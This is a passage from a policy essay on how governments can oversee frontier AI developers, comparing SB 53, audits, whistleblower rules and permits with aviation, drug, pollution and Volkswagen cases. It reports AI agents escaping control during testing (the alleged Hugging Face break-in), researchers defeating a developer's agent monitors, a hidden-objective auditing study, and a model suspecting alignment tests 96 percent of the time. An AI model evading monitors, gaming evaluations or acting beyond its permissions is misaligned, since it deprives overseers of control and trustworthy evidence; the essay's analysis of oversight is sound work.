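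In terms of Scholz's game, the FAA had a very strong threat, since Boeing couldn't sell the MAX without a certificate. The two sides had also dealt with each other for decades. But officials couldn't notice for themselves when Boeing held something back. They had delegated the tests, and much of the work of deciding which facts mattered, to people whose careers depended on Boeing.

After the first crash, the agency also lacked the will to act. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nothing changed. The agency had reminded pilots how to respond, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

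Delegation alone doesn't explain the disaster. No passenger died in an accident on a major American airline between February 2009 and April 2018, and those airlines mostly flew aircraft that manufacturers' employees had helped certify. In 2020 Congress kept the system but tightened it. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, the agency must approve the employees who represent it, and managers who put improper pressure on those employees can be penalized.

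Something like the MCAS change could easily happen with AI. Government testers examine one version of a model, and the developer may later give it new tools or more training. Testers who rely on the developer to tell them which changes matter are in much the same position as the FAA's engineers in 2016. They would be less likely to miss an important change if the developer had a duty to report changes and if they had the right to test again and to read some records without asking.

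### The American testers in late 2026

CAISSI would be the obvious place to start building a federal supervisor, but it was in poor shape by the end of 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November 8, cites two anonymous former government officials who said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Their account fits an earlier Reuters article, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. There they would report to Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

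Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could easily happen. Developers would take the centre's warnings more seriously if its staff worked alongside people who can block a release. But developers, especially those on bad terms with the administration, would also have more reason to fear that an honest answer could end up in a political dispute.

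The centre has also struggled to keep a director. According to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026), Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April, but the administration dismissed him within days and replaced him with Chris Fall. Fall resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has since been acting director. Developers could not expect to deal with the same director next year, so the first condition for cooperation was hardly met.

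The centre is also short of money. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart. If a specialist in AI security costs $500,000 a year, the whole budget would pay for 20 of them and leave nothing for computing. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues that federal pay ceilings probably make it impossible to keep hundreds of such specialists at salaries that compete with industry, and that federal hiring usually takes months. It also recommends planning to bring in outside experts for short periods during a crisis. That could help after an attack, but these experts would often come from the companies they had to judge. On September 30, 2026, the day after Trump and the developers signed their accord, the centre's careers page listed six teams, none of which was hiring.

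Other agencies can fill only part of the gap. The NSA has more money and excellent hackers, but it has less experience with biology or with AI systems that deceive their operators. CISA, the agency that normally works with companies on cybersecurity, was not part of the Super Intelligence Force when Trump announced it in October (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

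Outsiders can't easily judge how well any of this works, because so much of it is secret. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in June 2026 administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order. In a letter of June 26 (*CAISI Letter*, 2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing where possible, because researchers and businesses use its findings. The centre was still not publishing them in November. The Information reported that month that the administration was also refusing to release information about the testing framework. ARI says officials were regularly preventing releases using criteria they had not specified.

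The government has good reasons to keep its tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, and a foreign government could learn which attacks American officials fear most. The British institute keeps its methods confidential for the first reason, but it still publishes some results. The government could also publish its criteria for delaying a model while keeping the tests secret. If developers don't know the criteria, they can't prepare to meet them, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat two companies alike. The government could also publish the name of each model it tests, how long the tests took, which kinds of danger they covered and whether the developer changed anything as a result, without revealing the questions.

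## Published safety plans, audits and whistleblowers

California requires the largest frontier developers to write their own safety rules, publish them and follow them, but it does not prescribe which tests frontier developers must run. Anyone can then compare what a company does with what it promised, which nobody outside government can do with classified federal tests. But the company chooses what to promise and usually holds the evidence of whether it kept those promises.

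### What developers have to write down

California's SB 53 (Business and Professions Code section 22757.12) requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, responds to them, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights, and manages the risks of models it uses in-house.

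The company must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. A large developer's report summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The company can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

The public does not see the quarterly summaries of the risks from in-house models. Lawmakers originally wanted the assessments behind them published, but dropped this in amendments, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

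Developers that sign the EU Code of Practice write fuller documents, but mainly for officials. They give the AI Office their safety plan and, for each model, a report that has to explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Charnock and colleagues quote a requirement to describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The public may get only a summary. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in July 2025, have to show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

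### Holding a company to its own words

Developers know more than legislators about which safeguards work, so a law that lets them design their own can draw on that knowledge. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as "trust but verify." Companies design their practices and disclose the evidence, and officials check it. A large developer that breaks its published plan can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Safety staff inside the company can also point to the plan when a manager wants to skip a step.

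The idea appealed to people who disagreed about stricter laws. In October 2024, a supporter and an opponent of SB 1047, a broader California bill that the governor had just vetoed, wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. They proposed that developers publish their safety cases, which are arguments that a model will not cause a catastrophe. Scientists and the public would read each safety case and point out its mistakes, but no official would have to approve it.

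However, a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to review its agents' logs every week and misses five weeks in a year. If a court counted each missed week as a violation, the fines could reach $5 million. A competitor that promises to review logs "as appropriate" and does so twice a year would probably not be fined, even though it is less careful.

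A developer can also change its plan. SB 53 gives the developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification, so it could drop a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. This provision gives officials no power to reject the explanation.

### How much the plans promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the plans of 12 companies for the research group SaferAI. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and rated each company from 0 to 100 percent on each. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. Two other researchers checked all 780 scores for consistency.

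| Area | Median | Highest company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column gives the score of an imaginary company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion. Its overall score would be three times the median, so most companies could promise far more just by copying commitments others have already made. The gap is widest for governance, where banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. Even the imaginary company scores only 39 percent on risk analysis, perhaps because nobody yet has good ways to measure some of these risks.

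Companies' promises are often worded in ways that make them hard to test. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. Most said only that they might consider serious steps such as pausing development.

Some developers weakened their safety plans. In February 2025, xAI said it would have outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it had removed that commitment and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind wrote that it would update its safety cases through new testing, but in the next version of its plan it wrote that it may update them "if deemed necessary". That version also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models, so it can justify lowering its standards if another developer does.

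Both companies made these changes before SB 53 became law, so its fines can't have been the direct cause, although the companies may have expected the law. Anthropic changed its plan in February 2026, after the law took effect, and removed its commitment to pause even if competitors kept going. Unlike the other two, it explained its reasons at length, which let readers dispute them but did not restore the commitment.

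The scores measure companies' written plans, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its plan suggests. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model, although it had promised to share test results. The standard is deliberately demanding. SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, to write its plan. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, so it doesn't cover the February 2026 changes.

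### The first attempts at enforcement

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high. The group said OpenAI's safety plan required extra safeguards to keep any model with that rating from deceiving people or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI said the plan's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work by themselves for long periods. It told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law.

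A prosecutor in such a case would have to establish what the promise meant before proving that the company broke it. Any doubt about the meaning would benefit the company, even though the company wrote the promise.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, mainly over the Hugging Face break-in. He based the case on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. If the court accepts this argument, a developer could be liable for misleading statements about safety even when nobody has suffered the kind of harm that SB 53 requires for an incident report.

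Bonta is seeking court orders, repayment of any improper gains and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be much higher, because California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every person a company misled, and OpenAI has many customers.

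The complaint says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Some of the others may have been trivial, and OpenAI may still have been looking into them. But the public learned of them only because the state had started an investigation.

Even with a subpoena, the state did not get everything it wanted from OpenAI. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports Bonta's allegation that the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court had ruled on this when Bonta filed the case.

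Several advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX a few days earlier. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order rather than fines. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains. If a future attorney general chose not to seek them, nobody else could collect a fine for a broken safety plan.

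### Whether publishing discourages companies from examining themselves

Charnock and colleagues discuss a worry, raised by the research group METR, that a company may look less closely at its own governance if it has to publish what it finds. Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts this kind of deliberate ignorance, and here the motive would be to avoid public embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues give no figures on how often companies react this way.

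One proposal is for developers to write two versions of their safety plans. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted outside evaluators would get the details in confidence. The summary might say that staff use an unreleased model to write code and that software monitors the model's actions. The confidential version would say which parts of the training process the model can change and how testers fooled the monitor. This would keep the details from attackers and from the model itself, which might otherwise learn to avoid the monitor.

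They would prioritise the questions about capabilities and human review described earlier, as well as questions about which worrying behaviours the developer watches for, how it would respond, and what safeguards its in-house models have. Developers would answer every 90 days, or sooner if they significantly changed how they used their models.

A bad finding does a company less harm if it is confidential, since competitors and journalists don't see it. But the regulator does, and Charnock and colleagues accept that a company may still fear the regulator's reaction. They also think developers have only weak incentives to mislead in these reports, because a false statement could be used against them later. That seems optimistic, because a false statement hurts a company only if somebody discovers the truth, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't check a report without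 access to the models and the systems around them.

SB 53 already separates public from confidential information in roughly this way, but it has a gap because large developers decide how thoroughly to assess the catastrophic risk from their in-house models. A developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of that risk, so it has less to report if it assesses less. It can't ignore the risk entirely, because its published plan must describe how it assesses such risks.

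Outsiders with enough access can find what a company missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its in-house agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR has since assessed the most capable in-house models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part voluntarily, as OpenAI did when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

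### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An audit is supposed to solve this problem, but an auditor who wants the company's business next year has a reason to go easy on it. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from an experiment at factories in Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran before the one on inspections. They published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

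The state required certain factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution and sent the results to the regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. The researchers randomly put about half of 473 such factories under new rules for two years. Under these rules, they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams repeated some of the measurements without telling the auditors in advance which ones. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

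Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution. The independent teams measured the same chimneys and found that 59 percent of the factories did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they gave more truthful readings when the factory wasn't paying them. The dishonesty therefore came largely from the old rules rather than from a few bad auditors.

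The factories under the new rules also reduced their pollution modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest ones cut the most, presumably because they expected the regulator, which could fine or close them, to act once it had accurate readings. Accurate audits would probably have less effect where officials have no such power.

We can't tell from the experiment how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, the central pool and repeat measurements together. Paying auditors from a pool might do little if nobody checks their work. But Gujarat's regulator found the results convincing enough to adopt random assignment in 2015.

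Oversight of frontier AI has mostly copied the old rules. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but lets the developer choose them. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the procedures worked. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. The September 2026 accord calls for an outside auditor, but a developer that picks its own could replace one that asks awkward questions.

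Lawmakers could make developers pay into a fund and let a public body choose the auditors. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because few groups can test a frontier model, and many of their staff have worked for one of the developers. Repeating a measurement is also harder, because two competent teams can test the same model and get different results if one of them writes better prompts.

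A regulator could decide which AI auditors to trust by testing them on a model with a deliberately planted fault. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and failed. The result suggests that an independent auditor may not find much without access to a company's records.

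### What clinical trials show about weak enforcement

Drug and device trials show what can happen when a government requires disclosure and then does little to enforce it. A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of most such trials to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and normally to post the results within a year of completion. A rule that took effect in January 2017 clarified who had to report. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can seek fines of more than $10,000 a day from sponsors that fail to comply.

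*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), by Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre, covers 4,209 trials whose results were legally due. Sponsors had reported 41 percent of them on time and 64 percent in total, including late reports. The FDA had not fined anyone, though a fine of $10,000 a day would have come to $600,000 for a trial that was 60 days late.

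Drug companies did better than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials did better than those with few. This suggests that some of the others were disorganised rather than secretive, and had no office to handle the paperwork. Frontier developers have plenty of lawyers, so they would probably meet a clear deadline more often, but they would also be better at finding ways to comply without revealing much.

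The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. The health department's inspector general later checked 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that had results due in 2019 or 2020. Only 35 had reported on time, and 25 had not reported at all. The NIH could have withheld future grants, but it had continued to fund researchers who hadn't reported.

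Still, registration seems to have led researchers who took it seriously to report their results more honestly. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, examined large trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register in advance what they would measure, only 2 of 25 did. Medicine changed in other ways over these years, but some of the earlier researchers had probably measured many outcomes and reported the one that looked good.

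Outsiders could count the missing trials because each trial was on a public list before anyone knew its result. No such list exists for AI safety tests, so if a developer runs ten and reports seven, outsiders can't tell that three are missing. Legislators could require developers to register their major safety tests with a regulator before running them. A developer might respond by running fewer tests, or by trying each one informally before registering it, so legislators would also have to specify which tests are compulsory.

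### Employees who can report without permission

Employees may know that their company left a test out of its report. SB 53 protects some of these employees. A developer may not punish them for reporting or make them sign contracts that forbid it. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, as the National Law Review notes.

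The whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming may not be covered. An early version also covered contractors, who do a lot of the model testing, but lawmakers removed them, according to the California State Assembly.

According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, protected employees can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The first ground is narrow because SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. The second depends on the company's safety plan, because a large developer that breaks its own plan violates SB 53. If the plan promises weekly log reviews, an employee who reports that nobody does them has legal protection. If it promises reviews only "as appropriate",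 the employee has much less to report. Vague plans therefore weaken whistleblower protection as well as the threat of fines.

The only relief SB 53 offers a fired whistleblower is a court order for the company to stop retaliating and pay the employee's legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). California's general whistleblower law may allow compensation when an employee reports that the company broke a law, but it is less help to someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

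The EU's whistleblower rules protect more people, including contractors, former employees and job applicants, and have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. If a company punishes someone who reported a breach, it must prove that it had another reason. The AI Office has run an encrypted channel for anonymous reports since November 2025.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they were fired, quit under pressure or lost much of their responsibility.

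Financial rewards increased the share of frauds that employees exposed. In healthcare, an employee who exposes fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds there, compared with 14 percent in industries where such rewards were not available.

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in large cases. The same share of SB 53's maximum fine would be $100,000 to $300,000, which is less than many frontier researchers earn in a year. Fines would have to be much larger for a reward to make up for a lost career.

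The public does not yet know how often employees have used the California channel. The attorney general will publish an anonymised annual report starting in 2027. Some employees have spoken openly instead. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI staff who warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress would lead to a catastrophic loss of control. They could say this partly because, in May 2024, OpenAI dropped terms in its exit agreements that threatened departing employees with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company.

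### Penalties for false statements

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their safety plans. The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum fine is again $1 million, a tenth of the figure in an earlier version of the bill.

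A reader's comment under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that companies may respond by avoiding any discussion of catastrophic risk. A lawyer might well advise a chief executive not to speculate about it in interviews. The good-faith exception should protect an honest opinion, but saying nothing is still safer. The effect on the documents the law requires is probably small, because a company can't leave catastrophic risk out of its safety plan or model reports.

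A company can also mislead people by leaving things out. Suppose a developer knows of 80 incidents and publishes a page describing 27 of them. The page is false if the developer presents these as all the incidents, but a court might find nothing wrong with it if the developer presents them only as examples. The EU's rule is broader, since the Commission can fine a developer for giving it incomplete information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is the same as for failing to report an incident.

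To prove that a statement was false, and that the company had no good-faith reason to believe it, officials need to know what the company's staff knew at the time. They can learn this from internal messages, but only if they know which messages to ask for. An employee who has read the messages can tell them which ones.

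## Fixed safety rules and permits to release a model

California lets each large developer write most of its own safety rules and then holds the company to them. Governments can instead write the rules themselves, or require companies to get approval before releasing a model. Officials need a lot of knowledge to do either well, but the history of drug approval suggests that strict control can also produce new knowledge.

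### How a fixed rule works

Few legislators know how to secure a data centre. If they want to stop criminals from stealing a model's weights, they will usually state that aim in a statute and tell an agency to work out the details. The agency may then adopt a technical standard drafted by an outside committee. The committee knows far more than the legislators, partly because many of its members work for the companies that will have to follow the standard.

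Someone has to measure whether a company complies with a rule, so a workable rule names a quantity, a limit on it, a way to measure it, and someone to do the measuring. For example, an inspector can count how many employees have access to a model's weights, but can't measure whether the developer "protects its weights".

How a model is tested can matter as much as the limit it is tested against. Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that scores above a set level on a biological weapons test. Scores vary from run to run, and one dangerous model exceeds the limit 80 percent of the time. If its developer may run the test three times and submit the lowest score, the model has a 49 percent chance of passing (1 − 0.8³). If all three scores must stay below the limit, the chance is under 1 percent (0.2³).

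Schuett and colleagues divide enforcement measures into those that punish a past breach and those that try to prevent a future one. After a breach, a government can fine the developer, let victims sue it or take its model off the market. Beforehand, it can require a licence, a safety case or insurance. They expect governments to need several of these measures. A fine is of little use once a model has caused a catastrophe, but officials who act beforehand have to decide without evidence from an accident.

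### Which requirements suit a specific rule

A law can contain specific rules on some matters and broad principles on others, and Schuett and colleagues want lawmakers to choose separately for each requirement. Their reasons suggest that a principle is safer than a rule unless officials are fairly confident that they know which behaviour makes people safer, that it will still do so in a few years, and that they know enough to write it down rather than only to judge what a company has done.

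Securing model weights does fairly well on these questions. Companies and armies have protected valuable files for decades, and weights are just very large files. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to attack them and describes five levels of protection, each against a more capable attacker. Familiar defences include keeping few copies, limiting who can read them, and watching for large transfers. A rule can require all of these, and an inspector can check them without understanding what the model does.

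Even security rules can be too specific. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the National Security Agency called for "immediate" upgrades to cryptography standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. A law that had named one method of encryption might then have required companies to use a weak one. Nobody has a reliable way to keep out the best-equipped governments. Lawmakers could therefore write specific rules for protection against ordinary criminals and a general principle for protection against foreign intelligence services.

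Judging whether a model is safe does badly on all of these questions. The British AI Security Institute won't certify models because it thinks the science is too immature. Officials could easily enforce a law requiring every model to score below 20 percent on a named test, but a model that passed might still be dangerous if given a new tool.

A principle would instead require the developer to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and officials would judge its argument. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at assessing what companies do than at writing detailed rules, which supports using a principle. But an official who rejects the argument has to defend that decision against a rich company with better experts, without a numerical limit to cite.

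Lawmakers can still write specific rules about how a developer investigates its model. They could require the developer to report every run of a test, keep the transcripts, and give outside testers a month of access to the model. Each of these rules would make it harder for a developer to hide a bad result, without defining what counts as safe.

### The evidence that drug approval created

Before 1962, an American drug company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. It could start selling the drug if the agency raised no objection within 60 days.

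In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, thought the safety evidence was thin and kept asking for more. Her requests kept the drug from going on sale automatically. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, including only a small number in the United States, where the company had given it to doctors as an experimental drug.

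Congress responded with a stricter law in October 1962. A company now had to get the FDA's approval before selling a drug, and had to offer "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled" studies that the drug worked. In a controlled trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and a placebo or another treatment to similar patients, and compare the results. Such trials are expensive, and companies had run few of them before the law required them.

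The FDA also had to apply the new standard to drugs it had cleared since 1938. Panels of experts reviewed what companies knew about these drugs. By 1984 the agency had classed 1,051 of 3,443 products, or about 30 percent, as ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of the ineffective products for years.

A later study shows how much more a government can learn from a permit system than the public learns from voluntary publication. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what medical journals published about them. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published all but one of these. Of the other 36, journals left out 22, published 11 in a form that made the drug look effective, and published only three as failures.

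A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 94 percent of the trials were positive, when the FDA knew that only 51 percent were. To be allowed to sell the drugs, the companies gave the FDA bad results that they didn't give to doctors. This is strong evidence against the idea that strict control always reduces what officials know.

But a company has less reason to produce evidence once it has the permit. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious diseases on early signs that they work, if the company promises to complete another trial later. In 2022 the health department's inspector general examined 278 of these approvals and found that companies hadn't completed the promised trials for 104 of them. About a third of those 104 were behind schedule. A permit also doesn't make a company honest, as Eli Lilly showed when it stayed silent about the deaths from Oraflex.

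Permits can also keep useful products off the market. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after 1962, when American law began to require proof that they worked. He argued that patients lost more from this decline than they gained from avoiding useless drugs. New drugs also became rarer in Britain, which didn't yet require such proof, so the American law was probably only part of the cause. Officials also have an incentive to be too cautious, because the public will blame them if they approve a harmful product, but patients seldom know about a good one that they delayed.

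An AI permit would resemble the duty to test in the earlier worked model, except that a developer who skipped the test would lose all its sales. Some legislators want data as well as control over releases. The stated purpose of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Senate bill that would let officials demand code and weights, is to give Congress "empirical data" for its later decisions.

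The comparison with drug regulation is weakest on testing methods. By 1962 researchers had been running controlled trials for well over a decade, so Congress could demand an established kind of evidence. In 1970 the FDA specified what an adequate trial had to include. Officials who demanded proof that an AI model was safe would have no equally good method to require. Developers would have a strong commercial reason to find one, but also to persuade officials to accept something easier.

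### How Volkswagen passed a fixed test

A company facing a fixed test can prepare for the test instead of dealing with the danger. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars for years.

An American carmaker needs a certificate from the EPA before it can sell a new model. In the main emissions test, a car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. Volkswagen installed software that detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure. The software kept the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

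Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The researchers published the results in May 2014.

Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after the EPA and California's regulator refused to certify its 2016 diesels until the company gave an explanation. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

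Officials learned almost nothing from the fixed test about how Volkswagen's cars behaved on the road, so they needed outside researchers to know what to ask. But the threat of losing a permit finally made the company tell the truth. People who cite this case as an argument against strict regulation tend to leave out the permit's role.

Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise a test, but an AI model may recognise one without anyone having planned it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A model that suspects a test won't necessarily behave differently, but officials can infer less from its good behaviour about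 what it will do in ordinary use.

Since 2017 the EU has also tested new types of cars on public roads. For AI, officials could examine a random sample of logs from ordinary use, when the model would be less likely to detect signs of a test. They could also change the tests often and keep them secret, as the British institute does with its methods, though this would make it harder for developers to know what the law requires.

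### A weak rule on the wrong company

A rule can also fail because it applies to the wrong company. Many businesses adapt a general-purpose model for hospitals, law firms or banks, so lawmakers have to decide whether to regulate the original developer, the businesses that adapt the model, or both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), later published in PNAS, uses game theory to analyse this choice.

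The regulator moves first and announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both. The developer then either stays out or chooses how much to invest in its model's performance and safety. After seeing this choice, the specialist either stays out or improves both further and sells the product. The two companies share the revenue.

A made-up example shows what can go wrong. It leaves performance aside and measures safety in points. Each point in the finished product brings in $100,000, which the two companies split equally. Each point a company adds costs it more than the last, so adding 10 points costs $100,000 and adding 20 costs $400,000.

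| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $1.875 million | $1.875 million |
| 40 for the specialist | 0 | 40 | 40 | $2 million | $0.4 million |
| 30 for the developer, 60 for the specialist | 30 | 30 | 60 | $2.1 million | $2.1 million |

Without a rule, each company adds 25 points, so the finished product has 50. Neither adds more, because another point would cost it more than its half of the revenue that point would bring in.

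Now the government requires the specialist's product to have at least 40 points, which is fewer than it already has. The developer realises that if it adds nothing, the specialist will have to reach 40 alone. The developer's share of the revenue falls from $2.5 million to $2 million, but it saves $625,000 in costs, so it gains $125,000 by adding nothing. The product ends up 10 points less safe than it was without the rule.

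A minimum above 50 for the specialist would raise safety, as long as the specialist still earned enough from the product's performance to stay in business. A weak minimum does harm because the developer can leave safety work to the specialist and still sell the result. Laufer and colleagues prove that if both companies would invest in performance and safety without regulation, every game of this type with costs that rise as they do here has some rule that would backfire this way. This doesn't happen if the rule applies only to the developer.

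The last row of the table shows the second finding, that rules that bind both companies can make both better off. Each would gain if the other invested more, but neither can trust the other to do so. The rules remove that doubt. Companies may therefore have a selfish reason to support a well-designed safety law, even one that restricts them.

Both results concern how much effort each company puts into safety, not what it discloses. In the model, the specialist can see how safe the developer's work is, the regulator detects every breach, and nobody has anything to hide. The word "backfiring" may tempt people to cite the study as evidence that strict rules make companies secretive, but the model doesn't cover secrecy, and the rule that backfires is a weak one.

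The model treats safety as a single quantity that later companies can only increase, which is a large simplification. Laufer and colleagues note that adapting an AI model for a new use can weaken its safeguards. Their result is still a good reason to be wary of laws that regulate only the uses of AI and not its developers.

### The models the government held back in 2026

No US law required a permit to release a model in 2026, but developers began to need something like a permit. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in Lawfare, treats the result as a licensing system in practice.

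This happened within weeks of an executive order that ruled out using its voluntary testing framework to create a compulsory licence. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreigners. They are a blunt way to regulate a model sold over the internet, because a company that can't reliably exclude foreign users may have to withdraw the model from everyone.

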